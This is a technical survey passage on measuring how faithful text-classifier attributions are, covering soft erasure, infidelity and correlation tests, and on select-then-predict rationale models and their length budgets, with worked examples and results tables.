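The results also depend on whether the model can adjust to the missing tokens. Normally a transformer recomputes its attention weights for the altered text, so it can shift its attention to the words that remain. In a second version of the test, Huang and Chan prevented this by reusing the weights from the original text. Grad-ELLM then lost its lead on Llama, with an average Soft-NC of 0.500 compared with 0.532 for Value Zeroing.

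#### Whole tokens instead of parts of vectors

Huang and Chan keep or remove whole tokens, so a token with a score of 0.5 is present in about half of the samples and missing from the rest. Each sample is therefore a hard erasure of a randomly chosen set of tokens, and only the average over many samples is soft.

Zhao and Aletras argue that soft erasure keeps the input closer to normal text because it doesn't mask whole tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this argument, but their version does mask whole tokens, which undermines it. They acknowledge that the altered input may still differ from natural text. Their version makes the retained share easy to interpret, since it corresponds to an expected number of words.

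### The 2023 diagnosticity results

A difference in average size could also have affected the diagnosticity that Zhao and Aletras measured. They do not report how they scaled the random scores.

One of their examples suggests that the sizes did differ. For the news article about the softball team, Integrated Gradients gave many tokens nearly equal scores and got a Soft-NS of 0.962 and a Soft-NC of 0.997. Suppose all its scores equaled a. The sufficiency test would then keep a share a of every vector and preserve the prediction, while the comprehensiveness test would keep a share 1 − a and destroy it. If keeping more of the input never hurts the prediction, a must be above one half. The random attribution got only 0.315 and 0.003, which suggests that its scores were below one half on average.

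The results for whole datasets are less clear. If real scores were larger than random ones, both soft measures should favour the real attributions. Both did on Evidence Inference, where diagnosticity was 0.628 for Soft-NC and 0.560 for Soft-NS. On AG News, Soft-NC favoured the real attributions (0.649) but Soft-NS did not (0.294). A difference in size cannot explain this disagreement by itself, because in an additive model it would push both figures in the same direction. The retained-share problem may have affected the 2023 results, but the published figures do not show by how much.

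A better random baseline would shuffle each real attribution's scores among the tokens. Shuffling would preserve the scores' average and spread, so any difference in the result would come from which tokens get which scores. In the five-token example, shuffled copies of A have an average soft comprehensiveness of 0.1125, compared with 0.2125 for A.

### Equal totals favour concentrated scores

Even among attributions with the same total, concentrating the scores can still give an unfair advantage. A, B and C each have scores that add up to 0.75, and they get 0.2125, 0.1725 and 0.2025. An attribution that gives every token 0.15 has the same total and gets 0.1125. This ranking is sensible. But attribution D, which gives the whole 0.75 to t1 and nothing to the other tokens, gets 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. That is higher than the correct attribution gets, even though D wrongly implies that t2, t3 and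 t4 had no effect.

This follows from the formula for expected soft comprehensiveness. If an amount δ of score moves from token j to token i, the total stays the same and the result changes by

δ × (cᵢ − cⱼ).

Moving score from token j to token i raises the result whenever token i contributes more than token j. Starting from A, moving 0.10 from t2 to t1 raises it by 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.02. Moving more score to t1 keeps raising the result until t1 has the whole total or reaches the maximum score of 1. Any remaining score should then go to t2, then t3, and so on.

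With a total of 2, the best possible scores are therefore 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. These scores are the rationale of t1 and t2, whose soft and ordinary comprehensiveness are both 0.60. If the power correction raises A's scores to the same total, A's soft comprehensiveness is only about 0.45. So in an additive model, a soft test with a fixed retained share gives its highest score to a hard selection of tokens.

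Sweeping the target prevents any single rationale from getting the best result at every target, because its scores of 0 and 1 do not change when raised to a power. But it still favours widely spaced scores over accurate ones. An attribution can come close to the best result at every target if it ranks the tokens correctly and spaces its scores extremely far apart.

The sweep also makes the ranking depend on the choice of target, and soft erasure was meant to avoid that kind of choice. C does better than B at targets below about 0.35 and worse above that, much as C led earlier with a one-token rationale and B led with three tokens. The area under the curve gives a single ranking, but only by weighting every target equally.

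The correction also discards some of the information in the scores. Squaring A's scores gives 0.16, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, which would mean that t1 mattered four times as much as t2 instead of twice as much. The corrected test gives the squared scores the same result as the originals, because it can halve α to undo the squaring. Two attributions with very different values can therefore have identical curves, so Huang and Chan can't be right in general that methods that do well will produce "well-calibrated probabilities of importance".

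Huang and Chan checked whether their test simply rewards evenly spread scores. They concluded that it does not, because random scores were the most evenly spread and did poorly. This check does not address the advantage for concentrated scores derived above.

### Treating the scores as predictions

Another way to use every score is to treat the attribution as a forecast. If t1 has a score of 0.40 and t3 has 0.10, removing both should lower the probability by 0.50. The test removes sets of tokens and compares the forecast drops in probability with the actual drops. Exaggerating the scores doesn't help, because a forecast that is too high counts as an error just like one that is too low.

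Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, call the resulting measure infidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula as

infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where f is the model's output, φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change to the input drawn at random. For whole tokens, φ·I is the sum of the scores of the removed tokens, and the part in square brackets is the actual fall in the output. Lower values are better.

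Suppose the test removes each of the five tokens with probability one half. If d is the error in a token's score, a − c, the infidelity in the additive model is

¼ × (the sum of d²) + ¼ × (the sum of d)².

The second term is zero for any attribution with the correct total. A has no errors and scores 0. C has two errors of 0.10 and scores 0.005, while B has two errors of 0.20 and scores 0.02. The constant 0.15 scores 0.025, and D scores 0.044 because it gives t1 far too much and most of the others too little. The constant 0.9, which had the best uncorrected soft score, scores 4.24.

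Zhao and Aletras use the name "(In)fidelity" for a different test, which drops tokens in order of their scores until the predicted class changes.

#### The choice of removals

Infidelity depends heavily on which changes the test makes to the input. Yeh and colleagues allow several kinds, including replacing the whole input or only a subset of it with a baseline. If the test always removes the whole text, it checks only completeness, which means that the scores have the correct total, so A, B, C, D and the constant 0.15 would all get a perfect 0.

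Yeh and colleagues also show that many attribution methods can be understood as minimising infidelity for a particular kind of change. A test can therefore favour a method because both use the same kind of change. For instance, a test that removes random sets of words suits LIME, which fits its scores to a model's predictions on texts with words removed.

When tokens interact, there may be no attribution with an infidelity of 0. For example, a comment might contain two insults, either of which is enough to raise the probability of "attack" by 0.60. Removing one insult doesn't change the probability, but removing both lowers it by 0.60. If each insult is removed with probability one half, the lowest possible infidelity is 0.03, which is reached when each insult scores 0.20. These scores add up to 0.40 rather than 0.60, so they don't satisfy completeness. Shapley values do, because they split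 the 0.60 equally and give each insult 0.30, but their infidelity is 0.045. A high infidelity can therefore come from interactions in the model as well as from errors in the attribution.

#### Correlation over random subsets

A related group of tests checks whether the predicted effects rise and fall with the actual ones. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes *Sensitivity-n*, which takes subsets of n features and calculates the correlation between the sum of each subset's scores and the change in the output when those features are removed. The overall size of the scores doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

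In the five-token example, removing each token with probability one half gives correlations of 1 for A, 0.95 for C, 0.87 for D, 0.81 for B and 0.73 for any constant score. A constant score does not distinguish between tokens, but its correlation is still high because the test sometimes removes one token and sometimes four, and removing more tokens usually has a larger effect. With subsets of a fixed size, a constant score predicts the same effect for every subset, so it has no correlation. The other correlations are then 1 for A, 0.90 for C, 0.88 for D and 0.60 for B.

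ContextCite, which traces a generated statement to parts of the model's input, uses a similar test called the linear datamodeling score. This test removes random parts of the input, adds up the scores of the parts that remain, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the model's outputs. Over all 32 subsets of the five tokens, it gives almost the same results as the ordinary correlation: 1 for A, 0.95 for C, 0.87 for D, 0.81 for B and 0.72 for a constant.

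Infidelity and correlation rank B and D in opposite orders. D has the larger infidelity because its score for t1 is nearly twice the true contribution. Correlation does not penalize this excess, and it is higher for D because D identifies the most important token. Infidelity is the better choice if users will read a score of 0.40 as a fall of 0.40 in the probability, but correlation is enough if they will only compare scores with one another.

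### The five-token scores compared

The next table shows the results for the example. A lower value is better only for infidelity. When tokens have equal scores, the hard measures average over every way of breaking the tie.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | Mean over all lengths | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness at a share of 0.5 | Correlation over random subsets | Infidelity |
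|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.2125 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B (swaps t1 and t2) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1725 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| C (swaps t3 and t5) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2025 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| D (all on t1) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.3000 | Out of reach | 0.87 | 0.044 |
| Constant 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.1125 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| Constant 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.6750 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 4.244 |

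Uncorrected soft comprehensiveness is the only measure here that ranks a wrong attribution above the correct one. The average of ordinary comprehensiveness over all lengths ranks the correct attribution, A, first without using the sizes of the scores. Using more of the information in an attribution therefore doesn't by itself make a measure better, because its quality also depends on what it rewards.

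Each measure has its own blind spots, which hold for any additive model.

| Measure | What it uses | A change it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency at one length | The set of top k tokens | Any change that leaves this set the same |
| The average over all lengths | The order of the tokens | Any change in the scores that keeps the order |
| Uncorrected soft scores | The values, including their overall size | A different score for a token with no effect |
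| Corrected soft scores | The order and the relative values | Raising every score to the same power |
| Correlation over random subsets | The relative values | Multiplying every score by the same positive number |
| Infidelity with random subsets | The values, including their overall size | None, since only the exact contributions get 0 |

Tests that use only the order are still common. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. An attribution for such a model scores both pieces of the image and words of the prompt. They ranked these tokens, removed or restored them in that order, and measured how quickly the model's response became less or more likely. Their method, VTRACE, multiplies the scores of all image tokens by a common factor, so that the totals for image and text match the estimated contribution of each.

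When Yuan and colleagues ranked only the image tokens, this last step could not affect the result, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order. When they ranked image and text tokens together, it mattered only where it moved an image token above or below a word. VTRACE beat the other methods in this joint test, raising the average insertion score by 7.1 per cent and lowering the deletion score (where lower is better) by 18.0 per cent. These figures are evidence that its ranking is good, but they do not show whether a token with twice the score has twice the effect.

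### Testing only the top features

Checking the scores of only the most important items to save work can bias the result if those items are chosen by the scores under test. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) examined this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using features inside the language model GPT-2. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any one time. They then calculated SHAP values, which are based on Shapley values, for two classifiers that used these features to label film reviews as positive or negative.

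They measured each feature's real effect by increasing its activation and recording the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". They correlated the size of this change with the size of the feature's SHAP value. The table shows the results for three ways of choosing the features.

| Classifier | 20 random features | Top 20 by SHAP value | All 116 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.083 | 0.356 | 0.241 |
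| Small neural network | −0.298 | 0.471 | 0.210 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that selecting features by SHAP puts SHAP at a disadvantage against the other methods, because the top features all have fairly large SHAP values, which leaves less variation for a correlation to detect. But in the table, SHAP's correlations were higher for its top 20 features than for all 116. When they correlated signs as well as sizes, the correlations were lower for the top 20, at about −0.22 for both classifiers, compared with near zero for all 116. None of the correlations for the top 20 was statistically significant. The choice of features can change the correlation considerably, but these results do not establish that the bias always goes in one direction.

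The five-token example shows why judging an attribution only on its top tokens can lower or raise its correlation. With subsets of a single token, B's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with the effects of removing each of the five tokens, and C's have 0.90. If each attribution is judged only on its own top three tokens, B falls to 0.14 because its error is among those three. C rises to 0.98 because its top three exclude t3, which C had wrongly scored at 0.

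The negative results for random features also show that small samples can mislead. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the random selection ten times and got average correlations of 0.264 and 0.189, so their first draw was unlucky. They consider the results for all 116 features more reliable.

### Unimportant tokens and the cost of testing

When a test covers every item, unimportant items can dominate the result. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP values calculated for one sentence with values averaged over many sentences. For the linear classifier, the sentence's own values correlated at 0.414 with the effects of switching features off, while the averages correlated at −0.269. Much of this gap arose because many features were inactive in the sentence, so switching them off did nothing, and the sentence's own values reflected which features were active. Among active features only, the correlation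 was 0.202 for the sentence's own values and 0.285 for the averages.

Small errors on unimportant tokens can also add up in a long text. Suppose the five-token text had 95 more tokens that contributed nothing, and an attribution matched A on the first five but gave each of the others a random error of 0.02 in either direction. Its expected infidelity would be about 0.019, almost the same as B's 0.020, even though it is exactly right about every token that matters and B confuses the two most important ones. A developer looking for the main cause of a prediction would much prefer this attribution to B. Someone checking whether a model ignored a particular word might care more about the small errors.

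Averaging over many texts does not remove this penalty, because squared errors never cancel. A test could give more weight to important tokens, but someone would have to choose the weights without knowing which tokens are important. Using the actual sizes of the scores also does not guarantee that a test will be good at spotting random attributions. In the comparison by Chan and colleagues, the correlation between scores and the effects of removing tokens had lower diagnosticity than ordinary comprehensiveness.

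Huang and Chan's correction also takes far more computation than the AOPC versions of the two hard scores, which need only ten runs of the model per attribution. The correction uses 15 samples at each of 19 targets, or 285 runs for one text. Computing both comprehensiveness and sufficiency takes 570 runs, and comparing nine attributions takes 5,130. Generated text requires even more runs, because Huang and Chan repeat the test at every fifth token of the output.

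Tests based on random subsets can need fewer model runs when there are many attributions to compare. The removed sets don't depend on the scores, so the same model outputs can be used to test every attribution. With 300 random removals, comparing nine attributions would take about 300 runs in total, and adding a tenth would take no further runs for the test. Soft erasure needs new runs for each attribution because the scores determine what it masks.

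## How do models that read only a rationale set its length?

The scores in the earlier sections measure how well an explanation fits a finished model. A select-then-predict model instead makes its prediction from the rationale. Its selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and its predictor receives only those words and outputs the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) pioneered this design for neural networks in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained both parts together on labelled texts, without human rationales.

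A selector trained only to predict the labels accurately could select every word, which would make the model an ordinary classifier. The training objective therefore needs a sparsity budget to keep the rationale short.

### A price for each word

Lei and colleagues add two penalties to the prediction error. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't. For one text,

cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × Σ zₜ + λ₂ × Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

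The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the places where the text switches between selected and unselected words, so a higher λ₂ favours phrases over scattered words. A long text has too many possible selections to try them all, so the selector outputs a probability for each word. During training, the model samples a few selections and adjusts the probabilities to lower the average value of the objective.

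The five-token example shows how the weights affect the selection. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the predictor is fixed and the shortfall 1 − p(S) replaces the squared error. When λ₂ = 0, selecting a token lowers the shortfall by the token's contribution c and adds λ₁ to the penalty. The selection that minimizes the sum of the shortfall and the penalty therefore contains exactly the tokens whose contribution exceeds λ₁.

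| λ₁ | Selected tokens | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | t1, t2, t3, t4 | 0.95 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 |
| 0.08 | t1, t2, t3 | 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34 |
| 0.12 | t1, t2 | 0.80 | 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44 |
| 0.30 | t1 | 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| 0.50 | none | 0.20 | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |

The break penalty depends on word order. Suppose the tokens appear in the order t1, t3, t2, t4, t5 and λ₁ is 0.12. Selecting only t1 and t2 creates three breaks and gives a total loss of 0.44 + 3λ₂. Adding t3, which is between them, leaves one break and gives a total loss of 0.46 + λ₂. Any λ₂ above 0.01 therefore brings t3 into the rationale, although its contribution of 0.10 is less than the 0.12 penalty for selecting it. If λ₂ exceeds 0.19, selecting the whole text gives the lowest total loss because it has no breaks. This would rarely happen in a long text, because the penalty for selecting every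 word would be too large.

The weights have no natural scale. For beer reviews, which averaged 145 words, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004. At 0.0003, the length penalty for a 20-word rationale is 0.006, which is comparable to their network's squared error of about 0.009 on full reviews. They used weights from 0.008 to 0.015 for finding similar questions on a technical forum. Someone who wants rationales of a particular length has to train several models with different weights and compare the lengths of their rationales.

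The length can also change abruptly with λ₁. In the earlier case of ten tokens that each contribute 0.075, a model using the simple shortfall selects all ten when λ₁ is below 0.075 and none when it is above. A squared error would soften the jump, because each added token would reduce the error by less than the last. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in real training, where their implementation of this kind of model tended to select either the complete text or nothing.

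### A target share

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, let the user state the share of the text, r, that the model should select. If R is the share that the selector is expected to pick, training looks for the solution of

max over λ, min over the model's weights: prediction loss + λ × (R − r).

Training now adjusts the penalty weight λ, raising it while the model selects more than the target fraction r of the text and lowering it while the model selects less. In the five-token example, each token is a fifth of the text, so selecting it adds λ/5 to the loss. A target of two tokens would therefore move λ to between 0.5 and 1, or 0.10 to 0.20 per token, so nobody would have to guess that range.

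This requires a differentiable formula for R. Bastings and colleagues give each word a gate, a random number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the word's vector. They draw it from a distribution they call HardKuma, which gives nonzero probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1. The probability of a 0 has a simple formula, so the expected number of selected words does too. When they tried the same method with the plain on-off choices of Lei and colleagues, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

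On beer reviews, the HardKuma model selected exactly the target share of words, 13 per cent for appearance and 7 per cent each for smell and palate. Of the words it selected for palate, 89.8 per cent came from sentences about palate, compared with 80.2 per cent for the earlier model. A gate can also take a value such as 0.6, which passes on a weakened version of the word. The rationale then has graded scores, much like a saliency map, but a word with a gate of 0 still has no effect on the predictor.

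Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select whole sentences and state the desired share as a prior, π, the probability of selecting a sentence before reading the text. If pⱼ is the selector's probability of picking sentence j, then

loss = −ln q(correct label | selected sentences) + β × Σ KL(pⱼ, π)

KL(p, π) = p ln(p/π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π)).

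Here q is the predictor's probability, and KL measures how far the selector's probability p is from the prior π. With π = 0.2, the KL term is 0 at p = 0.2, 0.22 at p = 0 and 1.61 at p = 1. The penalty for selecting a sentence with certainty is therefore 1.39β larger than for rejecting it with certainty. When every p is 0 or 1, the prior is equivalent to a fixed penalty of β × ln((1 − π)/π) per selected sentence. For probabilities in between, it differs from a fixed penalty because lowering p below π also increases the KL term.

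Paranjape and colleagues compared the prior with a penalty, λ × max(0, share − π), that applies only when the share of selected sentences is above the target π. The table gives the average share that the model selected with each method.

| Dataset | Target | Penalty above the target | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| MultiRC | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% |
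| BoolQ | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The penalty does not stop a model from selecting too little, and on BoolQ the model selected only a fifth of what it was allowed. The prior kept every average within two points of its target, π, but someone still has to choose that target. Paranjape and colleagues suggest using the share that human annotators marked, or adjusting π until the balance between accuracy and length seems right. At test time they also take the top π per cent of sentences from every text, so the selector can no longer vary the proportion it selects from text to text.

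### A fixed number of words

Jain and colleagues avoid a length penalty by separating the steps. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and computes attribution scores for it. It then uses these scores to extract a rationale of fixed length k from each text. Finally, it trains a new classifier that takes only the rationales as input.

The rationale is either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score. With the word order used above and k = 2, the first rule picks t1 and t2, which gives a probability of 0.80, and the second picks t1 and t3, which gives 0.70. Jain and colleagues set k as a percentage of the text's length. They used the average share of the text that human rationales cover, rounded to the nearest ten per cent, or 20 per cent for datasets without human rationales.

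Zhao and Aletras criticise this same conversion from scores to a rationale, but here the attribution scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the new classifier makes the predictions. The new classifier reads only the rationale, so the rationale shows what it read even without the scores that the cut discards.

### What a tighter budget costs

The next table compares predictions from rationales with predictions from full texts. The beer-review figures come from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), for which Yu, Chang and colleagues trained their own version of the model with penalties. The FRESH figures are for the best of four variants on each dataset, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. The first three rows show accuracy, and the rest show F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

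| Budget | Dataset | Share kept | Rationale | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target share | SST, five classes | About 40% of words | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| Penalties | Beer reviews | 10% of words | 82.1 | 87.6 |
| Penalties | Beer reviews | 20% of words | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| Fixed k (FRESH) | SST, two classes | 20% of words | 81 | 90 |
| Fixed k (FRESH) | AG News | 20% of words | 91 | 94 |
| Fixed k (FRESH) | Evidence Inference | 10% of words | 68 | 73 |
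| Fixed k (FRESH) | Film reviews | 30% of words | 94 | 95 |
| Fixed k (FRESH) | MultiRC | 20% of words | 67 | 68 |
| Prior | FEVER | 20% of sentences | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| Prior | MultiRC | 25% of sentences | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| Prior | Film reviews | 40% of sentences | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| Prior | BoolQ | 20% of sentences | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Prior | Evidence Inference | 20% of sentences | 46.3 | 52.1 |

The rationales did worse in every row, by anything from less than one point to nine. The number of words in a rationale also depends on the length of the text. In SST, with 17 words per text, a 20 per cent rationale is three or four words, while 30 per cent of an average film review is more than 200. The loss depends on more than rationale length. On MultiRC, FRESH lost one point with 20 per cent of the words, while the model with a prior lost nearly five with 25 per cent of the sentences.

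A short input can even improve results. When Lei and colleagues searched for similar forum questions, using the full body of each question gave a mean average precision (a standard score for ranked search results) of 53.0. Using rationales with about 12 per cent of the words gave 54.6, probably because question bodies include a lot of irrelevant detail.

Paranjape and colleagues also trained and tested a model on human rationales alone. It beat the full-text model on all five datasets, scoring 85.9 against 65.6 on BoolQ. Much of the loss in the table may therefore come from selecting the wrong sentences. This comparison favors short inputs, though, because annotators who know the right answer may reveal it by what they mark. Training the selector with human rationales for a quarter of the training texts raised its score from 84.7 to 88.8 on FEVER and from 62.1 to 66.4 on MultiRC, but lowered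 it from 65.2 to 63.4 on BoolQ.

#### Results from 2026

Two recent systems apply the idea to medical data. Hou, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TEFM*, compress hospital records into short codes, from which a language model predicts whether the patient died. Their selector picks features of the record, such as diagnoses and drugs, under an objective with three terms:

loss = change in the compressed record + change in the prediction + 0.1 × Σ zᵢ,

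where zᵢ is a gate between 0 and 1 for feature i. After training, they keep the features with the highest gates. The table shows the accuracy of the predictions, in per cent, with SHAP scores and random selection for comparison.

| Features kept | Learned selector | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.3 | 81.3 | 65.3 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 80.4 | 65.0 |
| 15% | 78.9 | 78.7 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 74.3 | 60.4 |
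| 5% | 74.7 | 70.5 | 54.9 |

Accuracy was 82.1 per cent with all features. It fell only slightly until about a fifth of the features remained, then dropped quickly. The learned selector also started to outperform SHAP at that point. Hou and colleagues trained the language model on complete records, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliar input.

In *Tree-of-Evidence*, Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) predict hospital deaths from hourly measurements and passages from radiology reports. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The AUROC was 0.806 with all the hours and passages, 0.800 with five and 0.783 with only one. The losses are small partly because a single hour contains many measurements. The predictor also always receives X-ray and heart-tracing results, which don't count towards the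 limit on hours and passages.

Their system searches for evidence at prediction time. It scores each candidate set by

score = C + S − 0.05 × K,

where C is the probability of the class that the model predicted from all the evidence, S is 1 minus the distance between the new probability and the original one, and K is the number of units. While the new probability is below the original, raising it by 0.025 adds 0.025 to both C and S, which exactly pays for one more unit. Once it passes the original, a further rise increases C and lowers S by the same amount, so more evidence brings no gain.

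The search reached its limit without finding enough evidence for 30.2 per cent of wrong predictions of death, compared with 7.2 per cent of correct ones.

Both systems' results fit the older pattern. But both select parts of clinical records, so their results don't show whether selecting words from ordinary prose now reduces performance less than it used to.

### Scores over all tokens

Once the selector has chosen the rationale, replacing the words outside it would not change the predictor's output. A saliency map for the predictor over the whole text should therefore be zero everywhere outside the rationale.

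The usual tests are also uninformative for these models. Sufficiency is always 0, because the model predicts from the rationale alone even when it is given the full text. If selected words score 1 and all others score 0, soft erasure adds nothing because it removes the same words as hard erasure.

When an experimenter runs the complete system on altered text, the result depends on the selector as well as the predictor. If the experimenter deletes the rationale, the selector picks new words from the remaining text. If the experimenter supplies only the rationale, the selector may cut it further.

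The predictor is guaranteed to use only the rationale only if it receives the words themselves. Jain and colleagues point out that a transformer's vector for one word can contain information from every other word in the text, so vectors from a network that had read everything could give the predictor information about unselected words. FRESH avoids this by training the final classifier on the extracted text. Paranjape and colleagues block attention to unselected sentences in every layer of the predictor.

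The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predictor uses the words it receives. The prediction may depend mostly on two words of a ten-word rationale. Treating the rationale as the whole input and scoring all its tokens gives a meaningful measure of how much the prediction depends on each word.

### Signalling the label

The selector reads the full text, so it may work out the label and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words. In a two-class example from Yu and colleagues, the selector always picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The predictor learns this code and is always right, even though the one-word rationale doesn't contain the evidence for the label.

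A sparsity penalty encourages such codes. In the five-token example with λ₁ = 0.12, the best rationale that doesn't rely on a code is t1 and t2, with a loss of 0.44. Suppose instead that the selector picks t5, the useless token, to signal this class, and the predictor has learned to map t5 to the class. If the predictor then gives the class a probability of 0.95, the loss is only 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17.

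Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They assumed that the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes. If the selector and predictor then train together, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected, the best solution selects at most one feature per example.

Jethani and colleagues also demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits. L2X, which trains the selector and the classifier together, selected one pixel per image and still classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for a model given whole images. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, but the position of the selected pixel can serve as a code for the digit. They then gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly masked images, which had therefore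 never learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Signs of the same problem appear in text. Yu and colleagues built a selector that predicts the label from the full review, then uses this prediction to choose words. With 10 per cent of the words selected, this raised accuracy on beer reviews from 82.1 to 87.1 per cent, almost the full-text level. But the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1 to 68.4 per cent. In a second experiment, on sentences about appearance only, the selector left out most of the evidence: a separate classifier that read just the unselected words reached 85.8 per cent accuracy, against 87.0 per cent for the rationale.

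Jethani and colleagues proved that a selector trained jointly with a predictor can also omit a feature that only determines which other features are relevant. In their example, a doctor uses a blood test for heart damage to decide whether to rely on a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The selector can use the blood test to choose the right image and then show the predictor only the image. In their synthetic data, one feature played this role in every example, but L2X included it in only 24 to 62 per cent of its selections.

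### Repairs

Yu and colleagues add a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words. They train the selector to make this network fail while the main predictor succeeds, which penalises the selector for leaving out words that help predict the label. Combined with the selector that predicts the label first, this method brought the match with human annotations back up to 85.7 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 87.1 to 86.2 per cent.

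The repair was only partial. On the sentences about appearance, the unselected words still allowed 73.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.3 per cent for a classifier given no words. The method also conflicts with a tight budget when a text contains repeated evidence. If a comment contains two insults and the budget allows one word, the third network will succeed by using the other insult, even when the selector has chosen real evidence. If the budget allows more words than the evidence needs, the selector could include both the evidence and a code.

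Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning a code by training it on inputs with about half the features removed at random. The selector has to find short selections that work with this predictor. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8 per cent with its own predictor and 86.7 per cent with EVAL-X. In the synthetic data, it always selected the feature that determined which others were relevant, but it also selected more irrelevant features than some rival methods.

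The remaining gap of seven points suggests that the selector still exploited quirks of the predictor it trained with. Random masks also give the predictor little training on short rationales. For a 145-word review, a mask that keeps each word with probability one half leaves about 73 words, with a standard deviation of 6, so the predictor will almost never be trained on a 15-word rationale. Hsia and colleagues found that an explainer could still get a perfect score from EVAL-X by using tokens as a code. Jethani and colleagues experimented only on images and synthetic data, so their results don't show how well REAL-X works on text.

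In *FR* (2022), Wei Liu and colleagues have the selector and predictor share one encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. Other repairs had added more complicated terms, but *FR* needs only a basic penalty on length and breaks, similar to the one from 2016. The selector and predictor are still trained together to make the rationale as informative as possible about the label. A one-word code for the label would meet that objective, so sharing an encoder does not by itself rule one out.

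Training the selector and predictor separately removes the training pressure to develop a shared code. Nnamdi and colleagues train the predictor on complete inputs and freeze it before they train the selector. However, their search tries many combinations of evidence until the frozen predictor reproduces its original decision, so it may find a set that reproduces the decision because the predictor behaves oddly on incomplete input. FRESH, by contrast, does not train its selector to help the final classifier, but that classifier trains on the rationales and could learn any pattern in them that happens to reveal the label.

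None of these repairs explains why the selector chose the words it did, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge about FRESH. Suppose a film review contains both praise and criticism, and the selector classifies it as positive because it mentions a famous director. The selector can then pick "wonderful" as the rationale. The predictor does use that word, and an evaluator trained on random masks would also predict a positive review from it. But the director's name, which is not in the rationale, determined the outcome. Discovering this would require explaining the selector's choice as a separate prediction, with every word in the text as an input again.

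## Can a short selection be a complete explanation?

A classifier that reads a whole text may need only a few of its words to reach its prediction. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes explanations that consist of only such words, called minimal sufficient subsets. The model makes the same, or almost the same, prediction from a minimal sufficient subset as from the full text, but not from any smaller set within it. The tokens in the subset are not scored, and their number follows from this definition rather than from a preset k.

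Judging whether a selection gives "the same prediction" requires a standard, and *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses a threshold τ. A set of tokens is sufficient if the model's output reaches τ with every other token masked. Suppose the model in the five-token example assigns the class when its probability is at least 0.50. Then t1 is a minimal sufficient subset because it gives 0.60 by itself. The pair t2 and t3 is another, because together they give exactly 0.50 and either one alone gives less.

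### Finding sufficient subsets

Carter and colleagues call their sets sufficient input subsets and find them by working backwards from the full text:

1. Try masking each remaining token in turn, and mask the one whose loss leaves the output highest.
2. Repeat until every token is masked, and record the order.
3. Restore the tokens in reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored tokens are the first subset.
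4. Mask that subset in the original text. If the remaining tokens still reach τ, search them for another subset.

In the five-token example, the first search masks t5, t4, t3, t2 and t1 in that order. With τ at 0.50, restoring t1 is enough. The other four tokens still give 0.55, so a second search finds t2 and t3. The last two tokens give only 0.25, and the procedure stops. Other thresholds lead to other lengths:

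| Threshold τ | Subsets the procedure finds | Minimal sufficient subsets it misses |
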